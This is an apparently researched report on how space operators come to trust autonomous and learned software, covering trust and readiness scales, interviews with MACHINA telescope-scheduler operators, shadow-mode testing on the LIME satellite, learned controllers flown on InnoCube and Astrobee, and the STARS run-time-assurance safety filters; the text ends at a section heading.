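| 2 | Research code runs on simplified models | The designer understands how it performs the task |
| 3 | Core functions work in a simple simulation | A tester accepts and understands it |
| 4 | Complete prototype algorithms run in a small number of simulated scenarios | A tester does so in many conditions, including some that could cause errors |
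| 5 | The prototype runs in real time on highly realistic inputs | An operator accepts and understands it in simulation |
| 6 | Flight-standard code runs on relevant hardware, with normal and abnormal inputs | An operator does so in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype works in orbit or somewhere very similar | An operator does so in an operational environment |
| 8 | The finished system passes all formal tests, including stress tests | An operator does so in many conditions, including some known to cause errors |
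| 9 | The system succeeds in missions for several programs, under continuous monitoring | The whole community of operators does so in many conditions |

A trust level far above the readiness level suggests overtrust, and one far below it suggests undertrust. Suppose a learned docking controller passes every formal test with the crew that helped develop it. A second squadron, which has only seen a briefing, refuses to let it fly the last 50 meters. The controller is technically ready, but the second squadron may be right to wait for more evidence before trusting it.

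Hobbs and colleagues use docking to show how operators might gain that experience. At level 7, a real satellite practices its approach against a simulated one, so the two cannot collide. At level 8, two real spacecraft go through the approach in phases. Before each phase, the controller computes what it would do and requests the operators' permission. After docking, the operators back the spacecraft away and repeat the exercise from another angle or in different light.

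NASA built trust in this way on Mars. In December 2009 it sent software called AEGIS, which picks rocks for closer study, to the rover Opportunity. Controllers let AEGIS carry out more and more of the planning steps before they allowed it to make an observation. The rover had by then been working for almost six years, so its team could accept the risk. Operators of a missile warning satellite have fewer chances to take such risks.

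The scales need more work, and Hobbs and colleagues present them as a starting point for discussion. The code requirement at level 7 is "early prototypes", the same as at level 3, although level 6 already requires flight-standard code. The two scales also overlap, because a system can't reach level 8 for autonomy unless tests confirm that its operators understand it well enough to direct it.

A more serious problem is that the trust scale measures acceptance, so an entire community of operators could overtrust a system and give it a 9. Testing under conditions known to cause errors helps, but a better test might be to have operators predict before each run whether the system will succeed, then compare their predictions with the results.

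Neither scale has a rule for what happens after an update. In an appendix, Hobbs and colleagues summarize a separate machine learning scale that returns a deployed system to level 7 after any change made in response to monitoring or user feedback. The trust scale could use a similar rule.

### Training a model like a recruit

Bart Stewart, a founder of the Colorado laboratories and the data and AI officer of Space Systems Command, told Louque that building trust in a model is "the same thing we do with human operators". The service sends guardians to basic training so that others can trust them to perform as expected, and Stewart wants an equivalent for AI.

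The comparison with recruits is reasonable up to a point. Commanders cannot inspect a recruit's brain either. The service watches how recruits perform as tasks get harder and gives them more authority as their record grows, much as NASA did with AEGIS.

But basic training leaves much of what a recruit needs to know untested because nearly every adult already knows it. A recruit who passes a course on satellite control also understands that the satellite is valuable, that a strange reading is worth reporting and that an order has a purpose. Hobbs and colleagues draw on research in which people judge one another on ability, benevolence (whether the other person supports their goals) and integrity. A test on synthetic data measures only ability, and only on the cases it contains. A model that passes may still fail on a case that a person would consider only trivially different from those in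 the test.

A model can also change overnight, unlike a recruit. Suppose an update raises the accuracy of a model that classifies maneuvers from 98% to 99%. Over 10,000 cases, errors fall from 200 to 100, but all 100 may be in cases that the old version got right. Operators who had learned where the old model was weak would then check the wrong cases. The new model would also make the same mistakes at every console that runs it, whereas a poorly trained guardian makes mistakes at only one.

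In some respects a model is easier to vet than a person. Testers can run it through a million cases, reproduce a failure exactly, and freeze a working version and return to it if the next one is worse. "Basic training" for a model would have to end in a narrower certificate than a guardian's, valid only for one version doing one task in stated conditions.

### Policy in 2026

In its April 2026 AI strategy, the Department of the Air Force (2026) tells the Air Force and Space Force to move from "deliberate experimentation" to using AI throughout their organizations. It argues that some threats are too fast, numerous and complex for human operators to manage alone. It also promises fallback mechanisms, basic AI training for all personnel and validation "built for the speed of AI", but leaves the details to a later implementation plan. The department gives priority to vendors whose models the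 military may use for "any lawful purpose", a criterion unrelated to whether the models work.

The department's leaders have become more ambitious about what the tools should do. As a major general in charge of the Air Force's battle management programs, Luke Cropsey at first favored narrow uses of AI because operators would still know roughly what the results should look like and could second-guess the software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Later, as a lieutenant general, Cropsey spoke on a panel about AI agents, which carry out a series of steps toward a goal by themselves. Asked for a five-year vision, Cropsey called for "high trust human machine teams" that would increase lethality and speed exponentially, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *AI Autonomy in the Fight*.

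Agents make the earlier safeguard harder to apply because an operator may see only the end of a long chain of actions. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors that it never corrects, would complete 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Testing single steps would therefore badly overstate how reliable such an agent is, although the figure is only a rough guide because real agents correct some of their mistakes.

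Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said at the Air Force's main annual conference in September 2026 that the Air Force and Space Force must defeat rapidly changing, AI-enabled threats (U.S. Space Force, *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons*, 2026). Michael Hiatt, technology chief of the defense company Epirus, spoke there about trust in defenses against drones, where crews may have only seconds to act. He expects people to be in the loop at first, but eventually to start the process and then stay outside it (Barrett, *‘It’s not science fiction’*, 2026). Epirus has a commercial interest in that shift, and a drone attack leaves far less time to act than most work in orbit does.

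In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) concludes that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with agents. Of these, permissions are the most directly linked to testing. A commander could let an agent schedule telescopes once it has a good record of doing so, but still not let it move a satellite.

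## Interviewing future operators of the MACHINA telescope scheduler

MACHINA is Space Force software that decides which telescopes should look at which objects in orbit, and when. In 2024, while it was still in beta, researchers asked its future operators what it would need to do for them to trust it. The interviewees wanted help with pointing telescopes, but they would not let software decide which objects mattered most.

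### From an objective to a telescope

Most telescopes that track objects in high orbits see only a small patch of sky at a time, so each one needs instructions on where to point and when. The telescopes are spread around the world, and a plan for them has to allow for daylight, clouds and maintenance. Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, describe how MACHINA makes this plan. An operator states an objective, software agents break it into intents, and a scheduler turns the intents into requests to particular telescopes. Swindle, Blackhurst and colleagues (2024), in *A mobile, off-grid, robotic observatory for space domain awareness*, write that the program also covers processing and distributing the data.

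Suppose an operator wants to keep track of a foreign satellite in geosynchronous orbit overnight:

1. The operator enters the objective "object custody", a period from dusk to dawn, and a high priority.
2. An agent turns this into an intent, which names the satellite and sets constraints, such as at least one observation every two hours.
3. The scheduler works out which telescopes can see the satellite. It sends a request to one in Hawaii for 9 p.m. and to one in Colorado for two hours later.
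4. The telescope in Hawaii takes a series of images. Software matches the stars in them to a star catalog to establish exactly where the telescope was pointing, then measures the satellite's position against the stars.
5. The software checks whether that position fits the satellite's known orbit, updates the orbit and plans further requests. If the satellite has moved, the new requests have to find it again.

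The last two steps follow the processing chain in Harris, Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Decisive Mission Analysis Capability*.

The scheduler searches for the schedule that scores highest on a reward function, a formula that its users can adjust. Finding the best possible schedule is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to find it quickly for a large network. Researchers also have not agreed on a single measure of how good a schedule is. An operator therefore has no correct answer to compare MACHINA's schedule with, and has to judge it by the reasons behind it and its results.

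### The interviews

Fitzgerald and colleagues interviewed people from three groups. The first, user-developers, test new MACHINA features on telescopes in Hawaii, Colorado and elsewhere. These telescopes belong to the 15th Space Surveillance Squadron, which combines laboratory researchers with operators, according to Combat Forces Command (2025), its parent command in the Space Force. The second group, a detachment of the 18th Space Defense Squadron, watches for threats to important American and allied satellites, often under time pressure. The third, GEODSS operators, run a network of deep-space telescopes. The network has nine older telescopes at three sites, two of which now have upgraded equipment, according to *Space Force Accepts Upgrade to Deep-Space Telescope on Hawaii* (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

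The study's text lists eight interviewees: three user-developers, four people from the detachment and one GEODSS operator. Its table lists seven, with only three from the detachment. The interviewees' experience ranged from nine months to 40 years.

Each interview lasted an hour and used cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for finding out how experienced people make decisions at work. Experts often leave out judgments they make automatically, so asking about particular events helps. The interviewers asked about the job and its hardest parts, explained MACHINA, and then asked about times when the person had to improvise. They spent the rest of the hour on themes from earlier research on people and automation, such as predictability. For example, they asked whether detachment members ever set tripwires or automatic alerts, and what those alerts tracked.

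Three researchers attended each interview. They could not record at the detachment's building, so they took handwritten notes there. At least two of them then separately searched the notes for "cognitive requirements", the things that the operator and the software together must be able to notice, work out or decide. They found 22. All three researchers separately sorted these requirements by the kind of trust each would support, then met to settle their differences. They published only seven, as examples.

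### Four grounds of trust

For the sorting, the team adapted Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust between people. Its three parts are ability, benevolence and integrity, which Hobbs and colleagues also mention in their work on readiness levels. The team reworded all three to suit software and added task assignment.

| Ground | Between people | For MACHINA | What operators asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
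| Ability | The other person has the skills to be effective in some area | The software can do what the operator needs | Alerts when a telescope misses an important observation |
| Benevolence | The other person wants to do you good | The software and the operator share a picture of the situation and work toward the same mission | A view of what other sites are scheduling |
| Integrity | The other person keeps to a set of principles | The software performs as the operator expects | A preview of the schedule and the reasons behind it |
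| Task assignment | Not in the original model | People are willing to hand over the task | Priorities that only people set |

The alerts came up when four members of the detachment used a whiteboard to draw the screen they wanted. Their drawing had a timeline that an operator could scroll through, with successful observations in green and missed ones in red. Telescopes routinely miss observations, and most of the missed ones can wait until the next opportunity. The operators therefore wanted to mark some observations as critical, so that a miss would alert them to use another telescope. They also saw some use in an alert after several misses in a row.

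An invented example shows why they were so selective. If 10% of observations fail, an alert for every failure would go off 100 times per 1,000 observations, and operators would soon ignore it. If failures were independent, a given set of three consecutive observations would all fail only once in 1,000 times, but clouds over one site make such runs far more common. The whiteboard design also had a window showing the weather at each telescope, which would help an operator tell a cloudy night from a satellite that has moved.

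One interviewee pointed out that if two objects swapped places during a gap in observations, the system in use at the time would mistake one for the other.

Software has no goodwill toward its users, so the team substituted a shared understanding of the mission. Operators knew little about what other sites were observing or why. One suggested that a future version might let someone in Maui see what the Colorado site was scheduling, perhaps with a chat feature.

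In the interviews, integrity came to mean something close to predictability. One operator wanted a button to play a tentative schedule forward, because observations failed "for a variety of reasons not obvious to the users". A preview might show, for instance, that the only suitable telescope would be closed for maintenance. Users also wanted to know which objectives had produced a schedule. Predictability is a weaker quality than integrity, though, because a scheduler that always neglects objects low in the sky is still predictable, and operators may get used to the gap.

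Ability, benevolence and integrity describe how good the software is. Task assignment is different because people may want to keep a task for themselves however good the software is. The team took the idea from research on people working with machines, where it covers tasks that need human approval for cultural or ethical reasons.

### Who decides what matters

"I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself," one operator said. Fitzgerald and colleagues report that interviewees would not trust the software with priority decisions, because people are likely to have information that MACHINA lacks about political events and changes in the commander's intent. For example, if a diplomatic crisis broke out, a satellite that nobody had worried about for months could become the most important one within hours. This change would not appear in the telescope data, because the satellite's orbit would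 be the same.

A much simplified scheduler shows how much depends on priorities. Suppose a telescope has time for one more observation and the scheduler chooses the object with the highest score:

score = priority weight × chance of a successful observation

A routine satellite has a weight of 1 and a 90% chance of success, so it scores 0.9. A suspicious satellite has a weight of 5 but only a 40% chance because of patchy clouds, so it scores 2.0 and the scheduler chooses it. With a weight of 2, it would score only 0.8, and the scheduler would choose the routine satellite.

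In both cases the suspicious satellite ranks higher. An operator's ranking therefore only partly determines where the telescopes will point, because the weight each rank carries also matters. If developers choose those weights, they make part of the priority decision, perhaps without noticing. Operators who want to keep control of priorities need a say in the weights too.

MACHINA lets both operators and other software start objectives, each with a priority level. Letting software start an objective fits the operators' wishes only if a person has already set the priority for that kind of event.

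The operators' argument is more about information than morality, so better-informed software could weaken it. The team mentions a language model as a possible way of communicating with MACHINA, and a later version could presumably process news reports and might then detect a crisis as quickly as an operator would. The argument from the commander's intent is harder to answer. A commander may change plans in a conversation that no software has access to, and it is the commander's job to decide the command's goals, however much information the software has.

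One interviewee wanted a person to approve each schedule before it ran, and to adjust it for information unavailable to MACHINA. That would keep a human in the loop for scheduling the telescopes as well as for setting priorities.

### How far the interviews go

Cognitive task analysis suits small groups because it aims to find out what matters to experienced people, not how many of them agree. Even so, a group of seven or eight will miss some concerns. If one operator in ten had a particular worry, a random group of eight would have a 43% chance of including nobody who shared it (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). This group was not random, and only one person in it came from GEODSS. The four people at the whiteboard could also hear one another's answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had answered separately.

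Testing MACHINA is the user-developers' job, so they probably know its faults better than anyone. That makes them good sources on what goes wrong, but not neutral judges of whether the tool is worth having. Justin Fletcher, who co-wrote the study, had also co-written a technical description of MACHINA. This is a reason for some caution about the study's favorable conclusion about how closely the developers had worked with future users.

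The other interviewees were prospective users judging software that was still changing. People may not accurately predict what would earn their trust. For example, an operator who asks to see the reasons for every schedule might stop reading them after a month of good schedules.

The study did not measure operators' trust while they used MACHINA, so it cannot show whether the requested features would produce calibrated trust or just more trust. A polished preview could easily increase trust without improving its calibration. MACHINA would be convenient for testing how well operators can predict its failures, since each request ends in either a usable observation or a miss.

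### MACHINA in 2025 and 2026

Fitzgerald and colleagues recommended interviewing each group again once MACHINA was in use, but no such follow-up seems to have appeared. The program of the AMOS Conference (2026), the annual meeting on Maui where they presented the study, lists no talk with MACHINA or operator trust in its title. It does include new work on scheduling, such as a poster by the research organization MITRE on coordinating sensors.

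The main later publication on MACHINA reports a test without operators. Harris and colleagues ran the real software through ten simulated launches of an anti-satellite weapon. In each run, an unknown object appeared in low orbit and took roughly ten hours to climb to geosynchronous altitude. MACHINA received a few imprecise measurements, found that they matched nothing in the catalog, estimated an orbit and began sending requests to simulated telescopes. It scheduled an average of 62 observations per run, the first after about eight minutes.

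Yet the telescopes produced no usable observations while the object was in low orbit. It moved so fast that a short exposure might leave it too faint to see, while a long one might smear the stars that the software needed to measure its position. An operator would have learned much more from the red marks on the detachment's whiteboard than from the schedule, which would have shown the right telescopes pointing in roughly the right direction at sensible times.

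The test also shows when it would be risky to wait for a person's approval. The first orbit estimate soon drifted from the object's true path. Harris and colleagues calculated that the telescope that made the original measurements could still find the object by following that estimate for anywhere from about 10 minutes to more than 10 hours, depending on the run. If an operator had taken ten minutes to approve the first request, it would have run after about 18 minutes on average, which would have been too late in three of the ten runs. For telescopes elsewhere, the estimate was useless from the start in nine runs.

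A well-established orbit should stay accurate for at least a day, so a person usually has time to check the schedule for a known satellite that isn't maneuvering. For a sudden launch, it would make more sense for operators to approve the response in advance.

It is unclear how widely the Space Force uses MACHINA. Harris and colleagues called it operational in 2025. But Joint Commercial Operations, a military group that uses commercial sensors to watch for threats in space, wrote in its list of needs, *JCO Mission Gaps* (2025), that its link to MACHINA for redirecting sensors quickly "remains in development and testing". The main obstacle was finding enough sensors the group could afford to task, and trust was not a factor. The 18th Space Defense Squadron, the parent unit of the interviewed detachment, has a newer system called ATLAS, which the Space Force accepted for operations in late September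 2025. Ayre's *ATLAS* lists sensor planning and tasking among the system's uses.

Joint Commercial Operations planned a division of work similar to the one the interviewees wanted. The group already sent companies a ranked list of satellites to watch, but nobody coordinated the companies' sensors to avoid gaps or duplication. MACHINA would turn the list into requests and collect forecasts of what each sensor could see. The group also wanted software to order extra observations automatically whenever a satellite in the top two ranks maneuvered, so the ranking would determine which satellites got a quick response. The group still had no screen showing which sensors were working, when they could see each satellite and whether clouds were likely. The detachment had drawn much of this on its whiteboard.

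## Running a learned controller on the LIME satellite without letting it command

When a telescope scheduler such as MACHINA makes a mistake, the telescope usually just misses an observation, but a mistake by the software that flies a satellite can lead to the loss of the satellite. A cautious way to introduce such software is to run it in shadow mode, where it receives live data and records what it would do but cannot act. Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, tried this in orbit with a learned controller, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

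The learned controller ran on LIME, a satellite roughly 10 by 10 by 30 cm. In 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory picked the company NOVI to build it, according to Breaking Defense's *Building on DoD demos, NOVI plans dual-use imagery constellation* (2025). LIME launched on January 14, 2025, mainly to map where in orbit a satellite can exchange short messages with the Iridium communications network, according to nanosats.eu's *LIME Spacecraft*. The controller was one of several experiments on LIME's onboard computer.

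### Six phases

Because operators can neither follow a neural network's reasoning nor reach a satellite to repair it, Whitney and Melville propose building trust in six phases:

1. Engineers train and test the controller on a digital twin, a simulation built to match one particular spacecraft.
2. They explain its behavior in terms that operators understand, for instance by showing which action it picks in many different situations.
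3. They test its software and data connections on a model of the satellite on the ground.
4. They repeat those tests on the satellite in orbit.
5. The controller recommends actions, and operators approve them one by one.
6. The controller acts by itself, but only with types of action that operators have approved in advance.

Phase 5 keeps a human in the loop. The move to phase 6 can be gradual, since an operator might let the controller charge the battery by itself but still want to approve anything that involves the reaction wheels. Like the readiness levels of Hobbs and colleagues, the phases base a machine's authority on its operators' experience with it, but they set no criterion for moving from one phase to the next. Whitney and Melville attempted only the first four phases.

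### Training for survival

The digital twin reproduced LIME's mass, size, solar panels, power consumption and planned orbit. It gave the controller the satellite's position, velocity, orientation, rate of turn, battery charge and reaction wheel speeds. Reaction wheels turn the satellite by spinning in the opposite direction. Small outside forces gradually push their speed up, and a wheel at its maximum speed (a "saturated" wheel) can no longer help turn the satellite in that direction until the satellite slows it down, or "unloads" it.

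The controller could choose among three actions, each standing for a longer set of instructions to the flight software. "Drift" canceled any queued tasks. "Charge" turned the solar panels toward the sun. "Desaturate" turned the satellite to a suitable position and unloaded the wheels.

The simulation used thrusters for unloading, but LIME has none and relies on magnetorquers, electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field. Whitney and Melville tried several times to add magnetorquers to the twin, kept getting errors, and went ahead without them because the controller only picked general actions. Leaving them out is reasonable for learning which action to take, but less so for learning when to take it, because magnetorquers are weak and a satellite that depends on them has to start unloading earlier.

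Each training run covered six simulated months. The reward was the share of that time the satellite stayed operational, so a controller that kept it operational for the whole run scored close to 1. An empty battery or a saturated wheel ended the run with a score below −1. Whitney and Melville then kept the version of the network with the highest average reward.

### A controller that only drifted

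The second phase also checked whether the controller reacts sensibly to danger, which a high average reward does not show. Whitney and Melville varied two inputs, wheel speed and battery charge, and held the others at values typical of the simulation. They fed each combination to the network and plotted its chosen action as a color, with wheel speed along the bottom and battery charge up the side. The right action is debatable in the middle of the plot but obvious at the edges, where, for example, a satellite with an almost empty battery and slow wheels should charge.

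The first version of the network failed even there, making choices that looked random across the plot. Whitney and Melville then made the simulation harder by giving the satellite a smaller battery and lowering the maximum wheel speed, so that neglecting either would be fatal more often. The retrained network chose more consistently, but it chose to drift regardless of battery charge or wheel speed.

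The survival reward may be part of the reason. Suppose a satellite that only drifts survives 98% of its runs, and that each survival scores 1 and each failure about −1. Drifting then averages about 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96, so a perfect controller could score only 0.04 more. Random variation in training can easily hide such a small difference. Shrinking the battery was a sensible response because it should have widened the gap, but evidently it was not enough. Whitney and Melville now want a reward that reflects the satellite's mission as well as its survival.

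The plot is useful, and an operator can read it without understanding neural networks. It shows the controller's behavior only with the other inputs at typical values, so a controller that looks good on the plot may still behave badly when the satellite is tumbling. But the plot revealed a failure that the training score did not show.

### Wrong columns and wrong units

In orbit, the network ran inside a software container that kept it separate from the flight software. A script converted LIME's raw telemetry into the input format used in the network's training, and the network's choices went into a log.

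After launch, the team discovered that the telemetry columns did not match those inputs. Reaction wheel speeds, for example, appeared in the wrong columns. Some telemetry also used different units from the simulation. Whitney and Melville do not say which units, but a hypothetical case shows how serious this can be. A wheel turning at 3,000 revolutions per minute, with a limit of 6,000 (628 radians per second), is at 50% of its maximum. Software that compared 3,000 with 628 would put the wheel at 478%, and the network would still return an action as usual.

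To correct these problems, the new code finds each quantity by name instead of by column number and uses a software library to keep track of units. Whitney and Melville had not yet sent the new code to the satellite when they published.

The log also caused trouble because the first setup produced more data than the team was allowed to send down. The team cut everything except the network's choices, but then found it hard to match a choice to the telemetry behind it. They restored the missing data once they had a larger allowance. An operator can learn little from a logged choice of "drift" without also seeing how full the battery was.

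The abstract describes this as "demonstrating the RL algorithm's validity on orbit without granting it command authority". The results support a smaller claim, that the software ran on a real satellite, received live telemetry and returned choices without endangering anything. The best policy in the paper did not respond to its inputs, some of which were wrong. The paper also does not report the safe comparison, described in the abstract, of the network's predictions with the satellite's actual behavior. Whitney and Melville are more candid later in the paper, where they plan to repeat the first four phases until the controller passes.

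Flying the controller anyway was defensible, because phases 3 and 4 test connections, which does not require a good policy, and the satellite was not at risk. But an operator who hears that a controller has reached phase 4 will probably assume that it passed phase 2.

### What shadow mode leaves out

The flight exposed data faults that ground tests had missed, and finding such faults is the best reason to use shadow mode. Shadow mode can also show whether the software fits in the onboard computer's memory and finishes its calculations in time, and whether conditions in orbit resemble those in training. It cannot show the consequences of the learned controller's own actions, because that controller is not flying the satellite.

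Suppose a satellite's wheels gain 5% of their maximum speed each day, and its operators unload them every twelfth day, at 60%. A learned controller running in shadow mode chooses to drift every day. It agrees with the operators on 11 of every 12 days, or 92% of the time. The telemetry looks healthy because the operators keep unloading the wheels. If the controller had been in command, the wheels would have saturated on day 20.

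A careful reviewer would see the problem by looking at the twelfth days. Other disagreements are harder to judge. If a better controller recommended unloading the wheels at 40%, the log would show that it differed from the operators but not whether its choice was better, since nobody tried it. A well-run satellite also seldom has an empty battery, so months of shadow mode may include no emergencies. The plot of actions partly makes up for this, because engineers can set the battery charge to any value.

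One partial remedy is to start a simulation from each real situation and calculate what the controller's choice would have led to, though the result is only as good as the simulation. Another is to have people and software handle the same events separately and compare the results. Whitney and Melville describe a proposed mission called DORRE that would do this with eight small satellites and teams of students, scoring both sides on cost, timeliness, quality and risk.

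### Learned controllers in command

Most learned controllers for spacecraft have not reached the stage that LIME's has. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 203 papers in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* and found that the evidence still comes mostly from simulation. But a few teams have let a learned controller command real hardware in space.

On May 27, 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory let a neural network control Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that uses electric fans to fly around the cabin of the International Space Station. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network set the robot's force and torque directly. In about seven minutes, Astrobee undocked, turned, moved along a line and tried twice to dock again.

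The first docking attempt failed. The robot's software detected that the position error had passed a set limit and switched back to the standard controller, which held the robot still. The cause of the failure is uncertain, though Chapin and colleagues suspect that the robot's position estimate was wrong because the station had moved. A human operator started the second attempt, which succeeded while the ground had lost the signal. The test showed that a learned controller could dock the robot, but it did not show that it should replace the standard controller, which was more accurate both in simulation and on the station. The automatic switch is probably the more useful result for operators, because it worked during an actual failure.

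The first learned controller to turn a satellite in orbit flew on InnoCube, a German satellite that is the same size as LIME and launched on the same day. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) report in *LeLaR* that an earlier attempt on the European satellite OPS-SAT gave the network full control only in simulation and ground tests. Their own network commanded InnoCube's reaction wheels on October 30, 2025, and turned the satellite to within one degree of its target in 114 seconds.

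The team had trained the network entirely in simulation, with the satellite's mass distribution and other properties varied from run to run. The real wheels still behaved in ways that the simulation had left out. After being switched on, each could ignore commands for up to about 20 seconds, and at low speeds they sometimes stopped responding. Djebko and colleagues chose not to correct the simulation, because they wanted to see whether the network could cope. On December 17 it made seven turns in a row, six of them identical. The satellite's standard controller had attempted the same series two days earlier. These are the times, in seconds, that each took to settle within one degree of the target:

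| Turn | Learned controller, simulated | Learned controller, in orbit | Standard controller, in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (different starting positions) | 14 | 44 | Did not settle |
| 2 | 38 | 92 | Did not settle |
| 3 | 38 | 66 | 66 |
| 4 | 36 | 44 | Did not settle |
| 5 | 38 | 96 | 72 |
| 6 | 38 | 74 | 74 |
| 7 | 36 | 44 | Did not settle |

The learned controller settled every time, including in a second set of six more varied turns, where the standard controller settled in only two. The comparison favored the learned controller because nobody had tuned the standard one for one-degree accuracy. The strictest accuracy InnoCube's original mission needed was 17 degrees. Across both sets, the standard controller settled in five turns and was slower than the learned controller in only one of them. Both results rely on the satellite's own gyroscopes, with no outside measurement of where it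 was pointing.

In orbit, the network's turns took an average of 66 seconds, nearly twice the 34 seconds in simulation. If the network had flown in shadow mode, its designers could have estimated its turn times only from the simulation. They could have seen from the telemetry that the wheels were unreliable, but not how the network would respond when a wheel failed to carry out one of the network's commands.

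InnoCube's team first tested the network during a pass over the ground station, sending commands live. Later tests ran unsupervised for at most 15 minutes. A separate program, the "Safety Cage", limited the wheels' speed and torque. It was set to shut the network off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis, but never had to. Shutting the network off was safe because InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and gains power even while tumbling. A satellite that must keep its panels toward the sun, or one in the middle of docking, needs a fallback that does more than switch the network off.

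The Air Force Research Laboratory announced a similar flight in July 2026. Its engineers sent a CubeSat a network trained by reinforcement learning, which controlled the satellite's orientation without human intervention and, according to AFRL (2026), avoided hazardous conditions. AFRL did not name the hazards in the announcement, but *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) gives a typical example, in which a learned controller has to aim a CubeSat's sensor while keeping the sun out of its view.

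The arrangement on LIME was reversed, with the network holding command authority and the safety software running in shadow mode. That software combined a "watchdog" to detect situations outside those engineers had verified with run time assurance, which checks a controller's commands and intervenes near a safety limit. Running them in shadow mode shows how often they would have interrupted the network, including unnecessarily, but not whether their interventions would have kept the satellite safe. AFRL gives no figures for the network's accuracy or the safety software's responses, so the flight adds less evidence than InnoCube's.

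A learned system can also influence a satellite without choosing its commands. In *Learning in Orbit*, Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026) report 12 experiments over about a year in which they trained an image model on board a CubeSat and used it to find the Moon in thermal images. The control system then turned the satellite to follow the Moon. The model had no command authority, but if it had mistaken something else for the Moon, the satellite could have turned the wrong way.

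The most ambitious of these tests ran on a NOVI satellite that the companies involved did not name and that may have been LIME itself. In August 2026, Shield AI (2026) announced that its Hivemind software, originally developed to fly aircraft, had balanced the satellite's imaging tasks against its battery charge, pointing and health. The satellite led a group of six, of which the other five were simulated. Over 24 hours it carried out 189 commands that Hivemind had generated and a second program, SAFE, had approved.

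Hivemind therefore had command authority, subject to SAFE. The company Sedaro developed SAFE to predict the results of a decision by running a simulation of the satellite on the satellite's own computer. In an earlier test, the computer ran 150 simulations at more than 200 times real speed, according to Sedaro. At that rate, it could simulate one full orbit in about half a minute. SAFE is close to the remedy for shadow mode's main weakness, except that it uses its predictions to allow or block commands.

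It also does a job that Whitney and Melville's fifth phase gives to people. The satellite carried out a command every 7.6 minutes on average, so a person approving each one would have had little time for anything else, even with only one satellite to oversee. Shield AI credits NOVI's operators with "verification and validation" but does not say whether they approved individual commands. It also does not say whether Hivemind had learned its decisions or followed conventional optimization, so the test may not have involved a learned controller.

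The announcement also leaves out how many commands SAFE rejected. If SAFE approved every command, the test gave little evidence that it can stop a bad one. If it rejected many, operators would want to know what those commands from Hivemind would have done.

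## Putting a safety filter around a learned controller in the STARS program

In the three-year STARS program (Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Spacecraft), engineers at the Air Force Research Laboratory put a filter between the network and the thrusters. The filter corrects unsafe commands and lets the network carry on with its task. Switching the network off, as InnoCube's Safety Cage does, would be dangerous for a satellite flying a few dozen meters from another one.

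The program also assumed that operators would trust autonomy only if it was safe. AFRL's fact sheet *Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Spacecraft (STARS)* says that operators still find this kind of autonomy untrustworthy and that "safety must be incorporated to gain such trust". The program published a great deal on the engineering but hardly anything on whether operators trust the result.

### Inspecting a satellite

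STARS worked on a hypothetical mission in which one or more small satellites, the "deputies", fly around another, the "chief", to inspect it from all sides. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with one deputy, a 12 kg satellite that can thrust with up to 1 newton along each of three axes. The simulated chief is a sphere with 99 points on its surface. A point counts as inspected once the deputy has viewed it in sunlight.

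The network receives 11 numbers: three each for the deputy's position, its velocity, and the direction to the nearest cluster of uninspected points, and one each for the number of points inspected so far and the angle of the sun. It returns three forces. It has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each and only about 70,000 adjustable numbers, so it fits easily on a satellite's computer.

In flight, the same cycle would repeat several times a second:

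1. The network reads the current state and proposes a command.
2. The filter checks the command against a set of limits. It passes a safe command unchanged and alters or replaces an unsafe one.
3. The thrusters carry out the filter's output, the deputy moves, and the sensors report a new state.

Engineers call the second step run time assurance. The operator, who is on the loop, picks one of several networks trained before the mission, sets the limits, watches what happens, and can override the system with scripted commands.

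### Safety as an inequality

Let *x* be the state of the spacecraft, meaning its position, velocity and anything else that affects safety. Engineers write each safety limit as a function *h*(*x*) that is zero or positive when the spacecraft respects the limit and negative when it doesn't. For a speed limit, *h* is the limit minus the speed, so it measures the remaining margin. The spacecraft is in the "safe set" when *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every limit.

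The obvious formula for a limit is not always good enough. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, give the deputy and the chief a collision radius of 5 m each, so their centers have to stay 10 m apart. A deputy 11 m away and closing at 1 m/s meets that condition. It is also about to crash, because it can brake at only about 0.08 m/s² and needs more than 6 m to stop. The filter therefore uses a stricter condition:

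*h* = √(2*a*(*d* − 10)) − *v* ≥ 0

Here *d* is the distance in meters, *v* the closing speed and *a* the deceleration the thrusters can always deliver. At 11 m the formula allows a closing speed of 0.4 m/s, and at that speed the deputy can stop in exactly the one meter it has left. As long as the deputy starts inside this stricter set, some available command will keep it there.

### Switching to a backup

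The simpler kind of filter switches between two controllers. Call the network's command *u*_des (desired), the backup controller's command *u*_b and the command that reaches the thrusters *u*_act (actual):

*u*_act = *u*_des if the predicted next state is still in the safe set
*u*_act = *u*_b otherwise

Satellites already have a crude version of this called safe mode, a scripted response to faults. But safe mode interrupts the mission, and Hobbs and colleagues wanted backups that would keep the satellite on its task where possible.

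Switching suits fuel limits because a filter that needs thrust to enforce its other limits can't just cut thrust to save fuel. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs's filter predicts when the deputy will use up its fuel allowance and hands control to a backup controller shortly before then. The backup steers the deputy onto a closed ellipse around the chief, which it can follow without using fuel. In a simulation with a controller designed to waste fuel, the deputy reached this orbit in time and stopped using fuel.

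### Finding the nearest safe command

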